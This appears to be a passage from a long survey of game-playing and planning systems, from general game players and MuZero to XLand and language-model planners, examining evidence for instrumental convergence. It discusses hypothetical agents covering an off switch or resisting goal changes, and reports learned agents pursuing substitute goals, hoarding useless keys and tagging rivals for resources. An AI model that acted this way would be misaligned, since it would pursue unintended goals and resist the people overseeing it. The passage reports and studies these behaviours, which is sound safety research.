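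People who had to choose an intermediate aim for unknown games, and who had no interest in theories of power, settled on having more options and leaving rivals fewer. This is striking evidence for instrumental convergence. The permutation theorems suggest why having more options helps. Suppose that in a one-player puzzle, one move leads to a choice of 20 final positions and another to a choice of two different ones. If 22 different scores are assigned to these positions at random, the probability that the best one is among the 20 is 20/22, or about 91%.

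Limiting rivals is valuable in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because anything that hurts one player helps the other. The competition also included puzzles and games where players could do well together, but its playoffs matched two players against each other.

These measures also don't work in every game. In tic-tac-toe, every move fills exactly one square, so mobility is the same after any move and can't help a player choose. Genesereth and Björnsson report that general measures like this usually beat random play but do poorly in some games.

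The source of the aim also matters. The parcel robot's plan included covering the power switch because the search found that the goal required it, whereas the early game players aimed for mobility because their programmers built that in. This is good evidence that having options is useful for many goals, but not that a program will work this out for itself.

### The 2006 final

Jim Clune's program Cluneplayer won the first competition. It spent the start clock playing practice games against itself to find out how much weight to give each general measure, then used those weights to choose its moves.

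The method failed badly in the final of the second competition. The game was a variant of checkers in which players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer had weighted inverse mobility heavily, and according to Genesereth and Björnsson, the best way it could find to limit its opponent's moves was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without a chance to recapture.

Each sacrifice scored well on the measure because it cut the opponent's options from a dozen possible moves to one, which was to take the piece. On the next turn, the opponent could move freely again and Cluneplayer had one piece fewer. Fluxplayer, written by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, won the championship.

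Bostrom's argument concerns agents that limit others only because this serves their final goal. Cluneplayer limited its opponent even though this worked against its goal. Its search didn't reach far enough ahead to detect the loss, so it chose moves by the substitute measure. A designer who builds in a common subgoal as a shortcut can therefore get a program that pursues the subgoal even where it is useless. This danger differs from the one in the theorems, and in this case it made the program weaker.

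### How a program came to value kings and queens

*Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes a later version that estimates three things about a position. The *payoff* P is roughly the score if the game stopped there. The *control* C is the difference between the players' numbers of legal moves, divided by the largest total number of moves in any position. T is the probability that the game is over.

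The program works these out from the rules in four steps:

1. It scans the rules for things it can count or measure, such as the number of red kings or a piece's distance from the last row.
2. It plays random moves to collect sample positions, starting with 25 and doubling the number for as long as time allows.
3. It discards quantities that jump about from one move to the next, because they are a poor guide to who is winning.
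4. It fits formulas for payoff, control and termination to the quantities that remain.

It then combines them:

v = T × P + (1 − T) × [w × (50 + 50C) + (1 − w) × P]

The weight w is larger when control is more stable than payoff.

One of Clune's examples is cylinder checkers, where the left and right edges of the board join up. Players again have to capture when they can, and this was probably the game of the 2006 final, since the organisers introduced it that year. The final score depends only on how many more pieces one side has than the other, and a king counts the same as any other piece. After ten minutes of analysis, the program arrived at w = 0.659 and

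C = 0.087 × (lead in kings) + 0.042 × (lead in ordinary pieces).

Suppose red promotes a piece to a king. The payoff doesn't change, because red has as many pieces as before, but C rises by 0.045, which early in the game adds about 1.5 points to the value of the position. The rules award nothing for kings, and nobody had written into the program that they were useful. The program assigned them value because a side with more kings tends to have more moves.

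Chess is an even clearer case, because the program found no stable quantity related to checkmate and so evaluated positions by control alone. It gave a queen 0.097, a rook 0.092, a bishop 0.042, a knight 0.039 and a pawn 0.004. Chess players rank the pieces in much the same order, but they put the rook's value further below the queen's and the pawn's value much higher.

Clune built in the aim of having more moves than the opponent, but the program itself worked out which resources served that aim, in games it had not seen before. That makes it closer to what Omohundro described than anything in the planners. Its resources were still only game pieces, and it could gain them only by legal moves.

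Clune tested the evaluation in five games against an otherwise identical player that scored each position as if the game had ended there.

| Game | What the control formula counted | Mean score, full evaluation | Mean score, simple evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder checkers | kings and ordinary pieces | 59 | 41 |
| Racetrack Corridor | mainly walls on the two tracks | 100 | 10 |
| Othello | nothing stable found | 75 | 25 |
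| Chess | mainly pieces | 100 | 0 |
| Chinese Checkers | nothing stable found | 42 | 30 |

Control was not useful to the program in two of the five games. In Othello, it won by valuing corners and edges. A good strategy for a particular goal can therefore leave out an aim that helps with many goals.

The new version might also have avoided the 2006 mistake, because it estimated control from the number of pieces. Giving pieces away would lower that estimate even if the opponent had only one legal reply.

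### Fluxplayer and the end of the game

Fluxplayer scored a position by how close it came to satisfying the logical description of a win. If the goal is to have block A on B, B on C, and C on the table, ordinary logic treats the goal as false until all three facts are true. *Fluxplayer* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007) used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. In a simplified version, each true fact gets 0.9, each false one gets 0.1, and the program multiplies them. A position with two of the three facts in place scores 0.081 and a position with one scores 0.009, so the score rises as the program gets closer to the goal. With seven facts, all true, the product falls below 0.5, as if the goal were false, so the real formula sets a minimum value for anything that is true.

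Fluxplayer treated the rule for ending the game the same way. A position that didn't satisfy the goal scored lower the closer it was to a terminal state. In every game, the program therefore tried to keep play going until it had won.

Fluxplayer's preference for keeping the game going until its goal is true is the closest thing in these players to self-preservation. It resembles Pac-Man's preference for going right, since a game that has ended offers no further outcomes. But Schiffel and Thielscher wrote this preference into the formula, and it reverses as soon as the goal is true, so Fluxplayer then tries to end the game. A GDL player has no reason to keep rechecking its result, as Bostrom's paperclip maker could, because it can be certain of the result and no later move can add to a score of 100 once the game is over.

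### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2007 the winner was CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson of Reykjavík University. It used no mobility measure and no other general estimate of a position. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, describe how it played out large numbers of complete games in simulation and chose the move with the best average result. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, and each simulated game has four stages:

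1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, using the formula below to choose among them.
2. When it leaves the tree, it adds the first new position it meets.
3. From there it plays moves more or less at random for all sides until the game ends.
4. It takes the final score and updates the averages for the moves it made inside the tree.

In the first stage, it picks the action a in state s with the highest value of

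Q(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average score so far after taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. C is a constant that Björnsson and Finnsson set to 40 in their experiments. The second term is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried.

Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It tried one move 80 times, with an average score of 60, and another 20 times, with an average of 55. The bonuses are 9.6 and 19.2, so the totals are 69.6 and 74.2, and the program tries the second move again. Each try shrinks that move's bonus, so if it keeps scoring worse, the program goes back to the first. When time runs out, the program ignores the bonus and plays the move with the best average.

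The random games can make the program overrate a move. In Breakthrough, each side tries to get a piece to the far end of the board. CadiaPlayer at first rated highly the advance of a piece to a square where the opponent could capture it. Every reply except the capture lost, and an opponent moving at random usually chose one of those losing replies. Björnsson and Finnsson reduced the problem by making the random play favour moves that had worked in other positions. The improved version won 89% of its Breakthrough games against the old one, though the change made no difference in Connect-4.

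A program like this can still act as if it valued its options. The average score after a move is roughly the share of continuations that turn out well, so it is high when many of them lead to a win. But a hundred extra moves that all lose would lower the average, whereas they would raise a mobility measure. Options affect CadiaPlayer's choices only to the extent that they produce points. If captures were forced, the program would also have a good chance of detecting that players who give their pieces away tend to lose.

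The early players and CadiaPlayer also differed in how they treated other players. Kuhlmann and colleagues had their program class everyone as either a teammate, who always received exactly the same reward, or an opponent. Players whose interests only partly overlapped with the program's counted as opponents, because this reduced the computation needed for the search. CadiaPlayer kept a separate tree for each player and assumed that each was pursuing its own score, which leaves room for cooperation. Some of the older program's hostility therefore came from a programming shortcut rather than from its goal.

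Variants of this search won every competition from 2007 until WoodStock's victory in 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) describes WoodStock's approach as based on constraint satisfaction. A constraint problem has variables, possible values for each, and conditions on which values can go together. For tic-tac-toe, the variables could be the contents of the nine squares and the players' next moves, and the conditions would be the game's rules, written in GDL. Fixing one variable rules out values for others, so a solver can often discard groups of impossible continuations without trying them one by one.

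### Empowerment

Some researchers have gone further than the early game players and made keeping options open the only goal. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Formally, it is the maximum information that a sequence of n actions can carry to the agent's sensors at the end of the sequence.

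If each action has only one possible result and the agent can see the whole state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. It is therefore closely related to mobility, which, according to *Heuristic Search*, can also be defined as the number of states reachable within n steps.

With enough time and power, the parcel robot can reach all six arrangements of robot and parcel, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Without power it stays in a single arrangement, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. A planner told to put the robot in room B leaves the switch uncovered, but a robot that maximised its empowerment over a long enough period would cover the switch even though nobody had given it a goal.

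In 2014 Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested players based on empowerment in a box-pushing puzzle like Sokoban and a chase game like Pac-Man, without specifying how to win. The players did fairly well in both. Empowerment should help in the puzzle because pushing a box into a corner permanently reduces the number of states the player can reach. This gives the player a reason to avoid such dead ends, which planners can miss when they rely on relaxed problems.

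These results support the claim that keeping options open serves many goals. They are much weaker evidence about systems that accept goals, since an empowerment maximiser doesn't accept one. Its designers have already chosen power, in roughly Tarsney's sense, as its final goal. If such an agent resisted being switched off, that would follow from the goal they gave it.

### The competition record

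| Year | Winner | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | search with general measures |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | search with general measures |
| 2007, 2008, 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2014 | Sancho | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2016 | WoodStock | constraint satisfaction |

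The players generalised well within their kind of game. In the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer faced more than 40 types of game over four weeks. In the second half, when the games were more complex, it scored over 85% of the available points, while none of its closest competitors reached 70%. The organisers also arranged demonstration matches between the winning program and a person. A human won the first match, and the computer won all the others up to 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty.

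Björnsson and Finnsson found that extra computing power helped in every game they tested. They matched two copies of their program and gave one twice as much time. That copy won between 63% and 78% of the games in Connect-4, checkers, Othello and Breakthrough, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking at longer time limits. The competition rules allowed any hardware, and entrants took advantage of this. A program on a laptop could face one on a cluster of computers, and CadiaPlayer typically used 4 to 12 processors at once.

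Computing power is a standard example of a resource that serves almost any goal, and it measurably helped the players in these competitions. But no player could consider acquiring more of it. CadiaPlayer had a network connection, but it searched only over moves in the game, and no move in a game such as Othello could give it another processor. In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit. CadiaPlayer also started a new process for each game and suspended the old one, so it had no goal from an earlier match to protect.

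### Slow rules, hidden cards and video games

The most persistent weakness was speed. A GDL player has to derive every legal move and new position logically from rules that define even arithmetic from scratch. Kowalski and Szykuła compared a fast GDL program with Regular Boardgames, a newer language they helped design. The table shows how many random games each could complete per second.

| Game | GDL | Regular Boardgames |
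|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 104,500 | 526,930 |
| Connect-4 | 45,894 | 190,171 |
| Breakthrough | 2,735 | 19,916 |
| Chess | 45 | 523 |
| Amazons | 4 | 569 |

A chess program that simulates 45 games a second gets through only 1,350 in a 30-second turn. Kowalski and Szykuła also describe an experiment with a simple player for a narrower class of chess-like games. The language used to define those games identified the pieces and the board, and in several tests the player easily beat two advanced GDL players, one of them the 2014 champion Sancho. The programs ran on different hardware, so the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the difficulty Ernst and Newell had in describing many kinds of task to the General Problem Solver.

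Björnsson and Finnsson found other weaknesses. Simulations were too slow to be useful in games where both sides can shuffle their pieces around for a long time. Random play was "helpless" on hard single-player puzzles, where only one sequence of moves may lead to a solution. For the 2008 competition, they tried adding a heuristic based on relaxed problems, like those in domain-independent planners, but dropped it because it wasn't reliable enough across different games.

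GDL also assumed that every player could see the full state of the game. It could not describe poker or Battleship until Thielscher extended it to cover chance and hidden information. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson still called the programs that played such games rudimentary.

Video games were harder still. In the main events of the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, agents never see the rules, but they get a simulator that shows what would happen after any action. They have 40 milliseconds to choose each move and are disqualified if they take longer than 50. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that even the best approaches rarely won more than about half of their games in the competition sets. Variants of Monte Carlo tree search struggled to win more than a quarter of their games across the more than 100 single-player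 games available.

The agents also depended on an accurate simulator. When researchers made it inaccurate, or made the game sometimes ignore the agent's move, the good entries got worse and the simple sample programs rose to the top of the rankings. In a separate event without a simulator, agents had to learn from experience. One that used a neural network scored 61.5 on a test level that closely resembled a training level, then −1 and 0.3 on the next two.

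This matters for step 5 of the argument from arbitrary goals, in which a capable system prevails over people. By 2012 general game players could beat a person at an unfamiliar board game, but only when they had an exact description of what every action would do. Nobody can supply such a description for a conflict with people outside a game. Genesereth and Björnsson admitted that the technology had found no widespread use outside general game playing. They partly blamed the name, which made the work sound frivolous, and said the organisers had repeatedly considered renaming the contest General Problem Solving.

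### Sensors, effectors and a utility meter

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that these agents are "not general in any sense", because they almost always have easy access to a model of the game. An agent that starts with a perfect model has much of the problem already solved. They propose tests in which the rules change without warning, so that a rook might move like a bishop, or a player halfway through backgammon might have to play checkers with the remaining pieces.

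This criticism is too harsh on programs that could play dozens of games nobody had prepared them for, but it identifies what the designers were still supplying. What they supplied also kept the players harmless, because the rules of a game don't include the computer or the person who can turn it off.

Genesereth and Björnsson had already imagined taking the rules away in stages. In *inductive* general game playing, which some researchers had begun working on by 2012, a player sees examples of a game and has to infer the rules. The next stage was what they called "really general game playing". The player would get only a description of its sensors and effectors (the parts through which it can act) and a meter showing its utility. Its task would be to maximize the meter's reading. They thought it unlikely that anyone would work on this soon, although a few students had experimented with possible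 approaches.

Such a player would have to build its own model from its sensor data, and no rule-file author would decide what the model included. If the sensors could detect the meter, or the person who switches the player off at night, the model could come to include them.

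## Game-playing agents that learn: AlphaZero, MuZero and XLand

General game players needed someone to write down the rules. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published MuZero, a program that learned what it needed to know about a game by playing it. MuZero extended AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that still needed the rules. Both programs learned most of their skill instead of getting it from programmers. Training also built in their goals, whereas a general game player gets its goal from the rules at the start of a match.

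### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

Like CadiaPlayer, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain that it judges new positions with a neural network f instead of random games. The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search simulates many lines of play, favouring moves with a high probability, a high average value and few visits so far. AlphaZero then chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

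The network starts with random settings, and AlphaZero plays against itself. Training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, π is the set of move probabilities that the search produced, and θ stands for the network's settings, which the last term keeps small. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term pulls p toward π. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, imitating the search improves the network, and a better network improves the next search.

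AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Stockfish evaluated positions using hand-written features, including mobility and king safety, but AlphaZero's designers supplied none. If AlphaZero's network learned to favour positions with many legal moves, it did so because those positions tended to lead to wins, whereas programmers wrote that preference into the early general game players.

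### A model that nobody wrote

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) kept the tree search but replaced the rules with a learned model. MuZero's model has three parts:

- The *representation function* h turns the program's observations, such as an Atari screen, into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. It does the job of γ in a planning domain.
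- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times without making a move in the real game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Its model of Go worked well in searches much longer than the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. When each had ten seconds a move, MuZero kept pace with a search that used the true rules. In the Atari games, extra search helped much less, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

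Anyone can read a planner's domain file to check whether it mentions an off switch, but MuZero's hidden states can't be checked this way. Training shapes them only to predict rewards, values and moves, and nobody decides what the individual numbers mean. What they represent depends on what happened in training. Suppose the parcel robot learned this way. If the caretaker sometimes cut the power during practice, and the robot sometimes happened to cover the switch and then delivered its parcel, a good model would predict both outcomes. The search could then find that covering the switch leads to more reward. If the power never went off in practice, training would not lead the model to include that possibility. In Go and the Atari games, nothing on the board or screen represented the computer that ran MuZero.

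### New goals require new training

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out that AlphaZero had to train separately on each game. A copy trained for chess can't switch to Go, or even to a version of chess in which the checkmated player wins. Reversing the sign of v would not be enough, because v predicts the result when both sides are trying to win at ordinary chess. The training process is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, but the finished player doesn't accept a new goal.

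MuZero's goal is even more closely tied to its knowledge. The household robot's planner can use the same model of the house to water the plant or feed the cat. MuZero's model only has to keep what helps to predict one reward, so it may lack information needed for a different goal.

Much of the work that general game players did for themselves also went back to people:

| | General game player | AlphaZero | MuZero |
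|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Arrive as text at the start of the match | Programmers supply them before training | The program learns a substitute by playing |
| Description of positions and moves | One language covers every game | Designers choose an encoding for each game | Designers choose the form of the input and the actions |
| Preparation for a new game | Minutes | Hours of training on many chips | About 12 hours of training for Atari |
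| Changing the goal | Edit the rules | Train again | Train again |

Konen (2019), in *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research*, considers general game playing the harder task. Neural networks had achieved little at it by 2019, partly because the game descriptions ran too slowly for training and gave a network few useful features. So for a time, the strongest game-playing systems were not the ones that accepted new goals.

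### Goals in XLand

DeepMind next trained one agent on a huge number of goals and told it which one to pursue. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, coloured floors and simple objects such as cubes and spheres. Agents see it from a first-person view and can carry objects. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds. The other "tags" an object or a player, which disappears for three seconds and then returns to its starting place.

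The basic unit of a goal is a predicate, a simple statement that is either true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". Predicates use four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. An agent might have this goal:

(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (the black pyramid is on the orange floor)

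If φᵢⱼ is 1 when the j-th predicate of option i is true and 0 when it is false, the reward in state s is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

Suppose the agent is holding the purple sphere far from the yellow one, and the pyramid is on the orange floor. The first option scores min(1, 0) = 0 and the second scores 1, so the reward is 1. The agent can earn this reward at each of the 900 steps in a two-minute episode.

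Each goal has three options of three predicates, chosen from about 200, so there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals, compared with 8,191 for the household robot. But all of them are about where players and objects are and who can see or hold what. None can be about the length of the episode or the computer that runs the agent.

The network receives the goal and the image at every step and outputs an action without searching a tree. It never receives the reward as an input, so it has to recognise from the image that it has reached the goal. In one test with three options, an agent was looking for a way to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid next to the sphere was another option, and the agent switched to it.

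### What the XLand agents could and couldn't do

According to DeepMind, each XLand agent in the fifth and final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. During training, a program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 computer-generated tasks that it had not seen in training. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and they traced its failures to tasks that a person couldn't do either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. This is a weak test of skill, since the agent only had to reach the goal for one step out of 900. A better measure is its average score of 585 out of 900 on 42 tasks that people designed, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

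The agent scored nothing on some of the hand-designed tasks. Two of these failures bear directly on the argument about common subgoals. In one, the agent had to reach an object on the far side of a chasm by building a ramp. It fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place with no escape, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed they couldn't get trapped. In the other, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player was following it around, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never tried this. It learned to lead the player there after about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task.

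The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row, although it sometimes built one. In a world without ramps, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it.

The learned agent that walked into the chasm is an exception to the idea that agents keep their options open. Staying out would have been useful, and a planner with the chasm in its model would have rejected any route that ended there. The learned agent walked in because training had never made avoiding traps worthwhile.

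### Habits that serve many goals

Some behaviour did recur across goals. When the agent didn't know how to reach its goal, it moved objects around until something worked. It often sought out other players to see what they were doing. If another player was holding an object that mattered to its goal, it tended to tag that player, whatever that player intended to do with it.

Tagging others to get at an object is a mild form of the conflict over resources that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. Nobody programmed the agent to do this, and it appeared under many goals. But the XLand agent tags other players because doing so was rewarded in training, not because it worked out that its goal required it, as a planner would. It may therefore tag a player who would have put the object where the agent wanted it. Stooke and colleagues describe these habits without counting how often they occurred, so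 the evidence is suggestive at best.

They did measure conflict in two games designed for this, by matching 13 versions of the agent from different stages of training against one another. In the first game, an agent could use either of two spheres, one of which its opponent might need. Later versions increasingly left that sphere alone, even though this didn't clearly improve their scores. The second game resembled Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself, but it tended to dominate versions from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues think it may be harder to cooperate with a less capable partner. Still, the result counts against the hope that agents that cooperate with equals will also cooperate with weaker parties.

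Another experiment tested whether the agent would accept a new goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks, it did almost as well after the change as an agent that had just started on the new goal. Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted such a change. The result shows that a capable agent can take a new goal without continuing to pursue the old one. It doesn't rule out resistance in other systems, because the XLand agent had no way to prevent the change and no experience that could have taught it to try.

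Agents could hardly learn a habit of survival in XLand, because a tagged player came back after three seconds and every episode lasted the same number of steps, whatever the agent did.

### Learning the rules during play

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), the successor to the original XLand agent. AdA also receives its goal as an input, but in its version of XLand the rules vary from task to task and may be partly hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and produce a purple cube. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

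AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can try combinations of objects, find one that works and then repeat it faster, all without any change to the network's weights. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, both AdA and human players improved within a few attempts. The people played over a slow connection, so their scores may understate their ability. They also solved some tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training.

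AdA partly resembles the player Genesereth and Björnsson imagined, which would have to work out its world through its sensors. AdA could learn about objects that nobody had described to it, but only in short experiments within a simulator.

### Instructions across many games

*SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that takes requests in ordinary language instead of XLand's logical formulas. It talks with its user and plays many commercial and experimental 3D games. The agent is built on Google's language model Gemini, whereas DeepMind trained the XLand agents from scratch. It comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor, SIMA 1, and also copes with games it has not seen before. It can learn new skills in an unfamiliar game by practising on tasks that Gemini sets and scores, whereas XLand's designers had to use formulas and a task generator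 for this.

A formula in XLand is either true or false in a given state, but a request such as "make the base safe" needs interpretation, and a model that scores the result can make mistakes. Gemini's training text also covers far more than any game, including computers, the people who run them, and money. An agent like SIMA 2 may therefore have learned a good deal about off switches, even though its actions only move a character around a game. In the planners and board-game players, the available information and the possible effects were usually about equally narrow.

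### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Learning adds a fault that the earlier systems didn't have. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that kept their skills in a new situation but used them to pursue something other than what the designers had rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

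In the researchers' simplest example, an agent plays CoinRun, a game where it must dodge enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, apparently because it had learned to go right. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there.

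The keys-and-chests experiment is more relevant to instrumental convergence. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. It is rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses the game and illustrates the problem with numbers. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open only three chests and needs every key. An agent that values keys for their own sake will do nearly as well as one that values only opening chests, so their rewards barely differ. With 10 keys and 3 chests, three keys are enough, and collecting the other seven wastes time.

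In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. Thorstad briefly describes the agent as ignoring the chests, which is a little too strong, since it did open some.

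Omohundro expected systems to gather resources because they would work out that resources help. This agent kept gathering a resource after it stopped helping, because training had made gathering it something like a goal in itself. Cluneplayer did much the same in the 2006 final when it gave away pieces to limit its opponent's moves, but a programmer had given it that substitute aim. The agent in the maze only lost time, but Langosco and colleagues worry about the same fault in stronger systems, since an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

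More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But designers have to know which coincidence to remove from training, and in a complicated world there may be many.

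A planner that reads its goal from a file cannot fail in this way. LAMA checks its plans against the goal as written, and it has no training phase in which "collect keys" could take the place of "open the chests". If someone adds seven spare keys to the task file, a chest still has to be open for the goal to be true. LAMA's first plan is often wasteful, so it may include picking up an unnecessary key, but that key won't count toward the goal. The planner can still do damage while pursuing exactly the goal in the file, either because the goal leaves something out, as with the deleted thesis, or because the model is wrong.

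Agents that receive goals as inputs fall somewhere in between. The XLand agent receives its goal as a formula, but training determines how its network responds. Training on varied goals gives some protection, because an agent that ignored the formula would have done badly. It gives much less protection against an agent learning a substitute goal that matched the given one in nearly all the training tasks. Testing whether an agent pursues the goal it was given requires a situation where that goal and a likely substitute call for different actions, such as a maze with ten keys and three chests.

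## Language models given planning problems and chess games

A language model takes its goal as text, so the same model can receive a planning problem in PDDL, the format the LAMA planner reads, and then a request in English to win at chess. It doesn't need retraining in between, whereas DeepMind had to retrain AlphaZero for each game.

### Planning without a search program

For several years, researchers argued that language models could not plan, and older models do fail badly. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, solves none of the 360 problems on which Corrêa and colleagues tested the planner LAMA and two competition-winning planners. GPT-4.1 solves 20 and GPT-5 solves 205, one more than LAMA. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245, 11 more than the best of the three planners.

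Each model received the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt to write out the entire plan and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or any other program. A validation program then checked every step. The problems were new, so their solutions are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

The last column of the table comes from a second test, where random strings replaced the names of all the actions, objects and facts.

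| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
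| All eight | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The models do best where the same few actions repeat, as in Spanner and Childsnack. The planners still do much better in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban.

Scrambling the names makes no difference to a planner, but it cut the number of problems GPT-5 solved from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. Familiarity with similar puzzles may therefore have helped. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition probably explains little of its score.

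Some of the models' plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a correct 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, so people cannot rely on these models to fail at long plans.

The planners run on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finish in seconds, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A planner's answer is also certain to work in its model of the problem, whereas a language model can return a plan that fails. Planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan.

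Smaller models remain weak at working out which facts can be reached and which are landmarks, and this bears on common subgoals. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but they improved much less at identifying reachable facts and landmarks. An agent with this weakness might not notice that its task requires covering a switch, although it could still stumble on that step while trying things out, as FF's search does.

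### Letting the model write the files

A person writes LAMA's input files and so decides what a plan can include. Language models can now do part of this job.

In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three lighter models block-stacking problems described in English. When the models had to produce the plan themselves, none solved more than 20% of the problems with 30 blocks. When they only wrote the task file for a planner, one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, made no errors with up to 100 blocks. The planner, however, ran out of time on the larger problems.

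A planning problem described in one short sentence, such as "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack", can take tens of thousands of lines to write in PDDL. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file, and the best models then kept perfect accuracy as the problems grew.

The language model can also write the part that chooses the actions. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave a model a domain file and two sample problems, and asked for a Python program that picks an action in any state. If the program picks an impossible action, the surrounding code substitutes a random possible one, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. The model writes one program per domain, and that program handles every problem in the domain without further help. These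 programs solved more competition problems than conventional planners did within the same time and memory limits.

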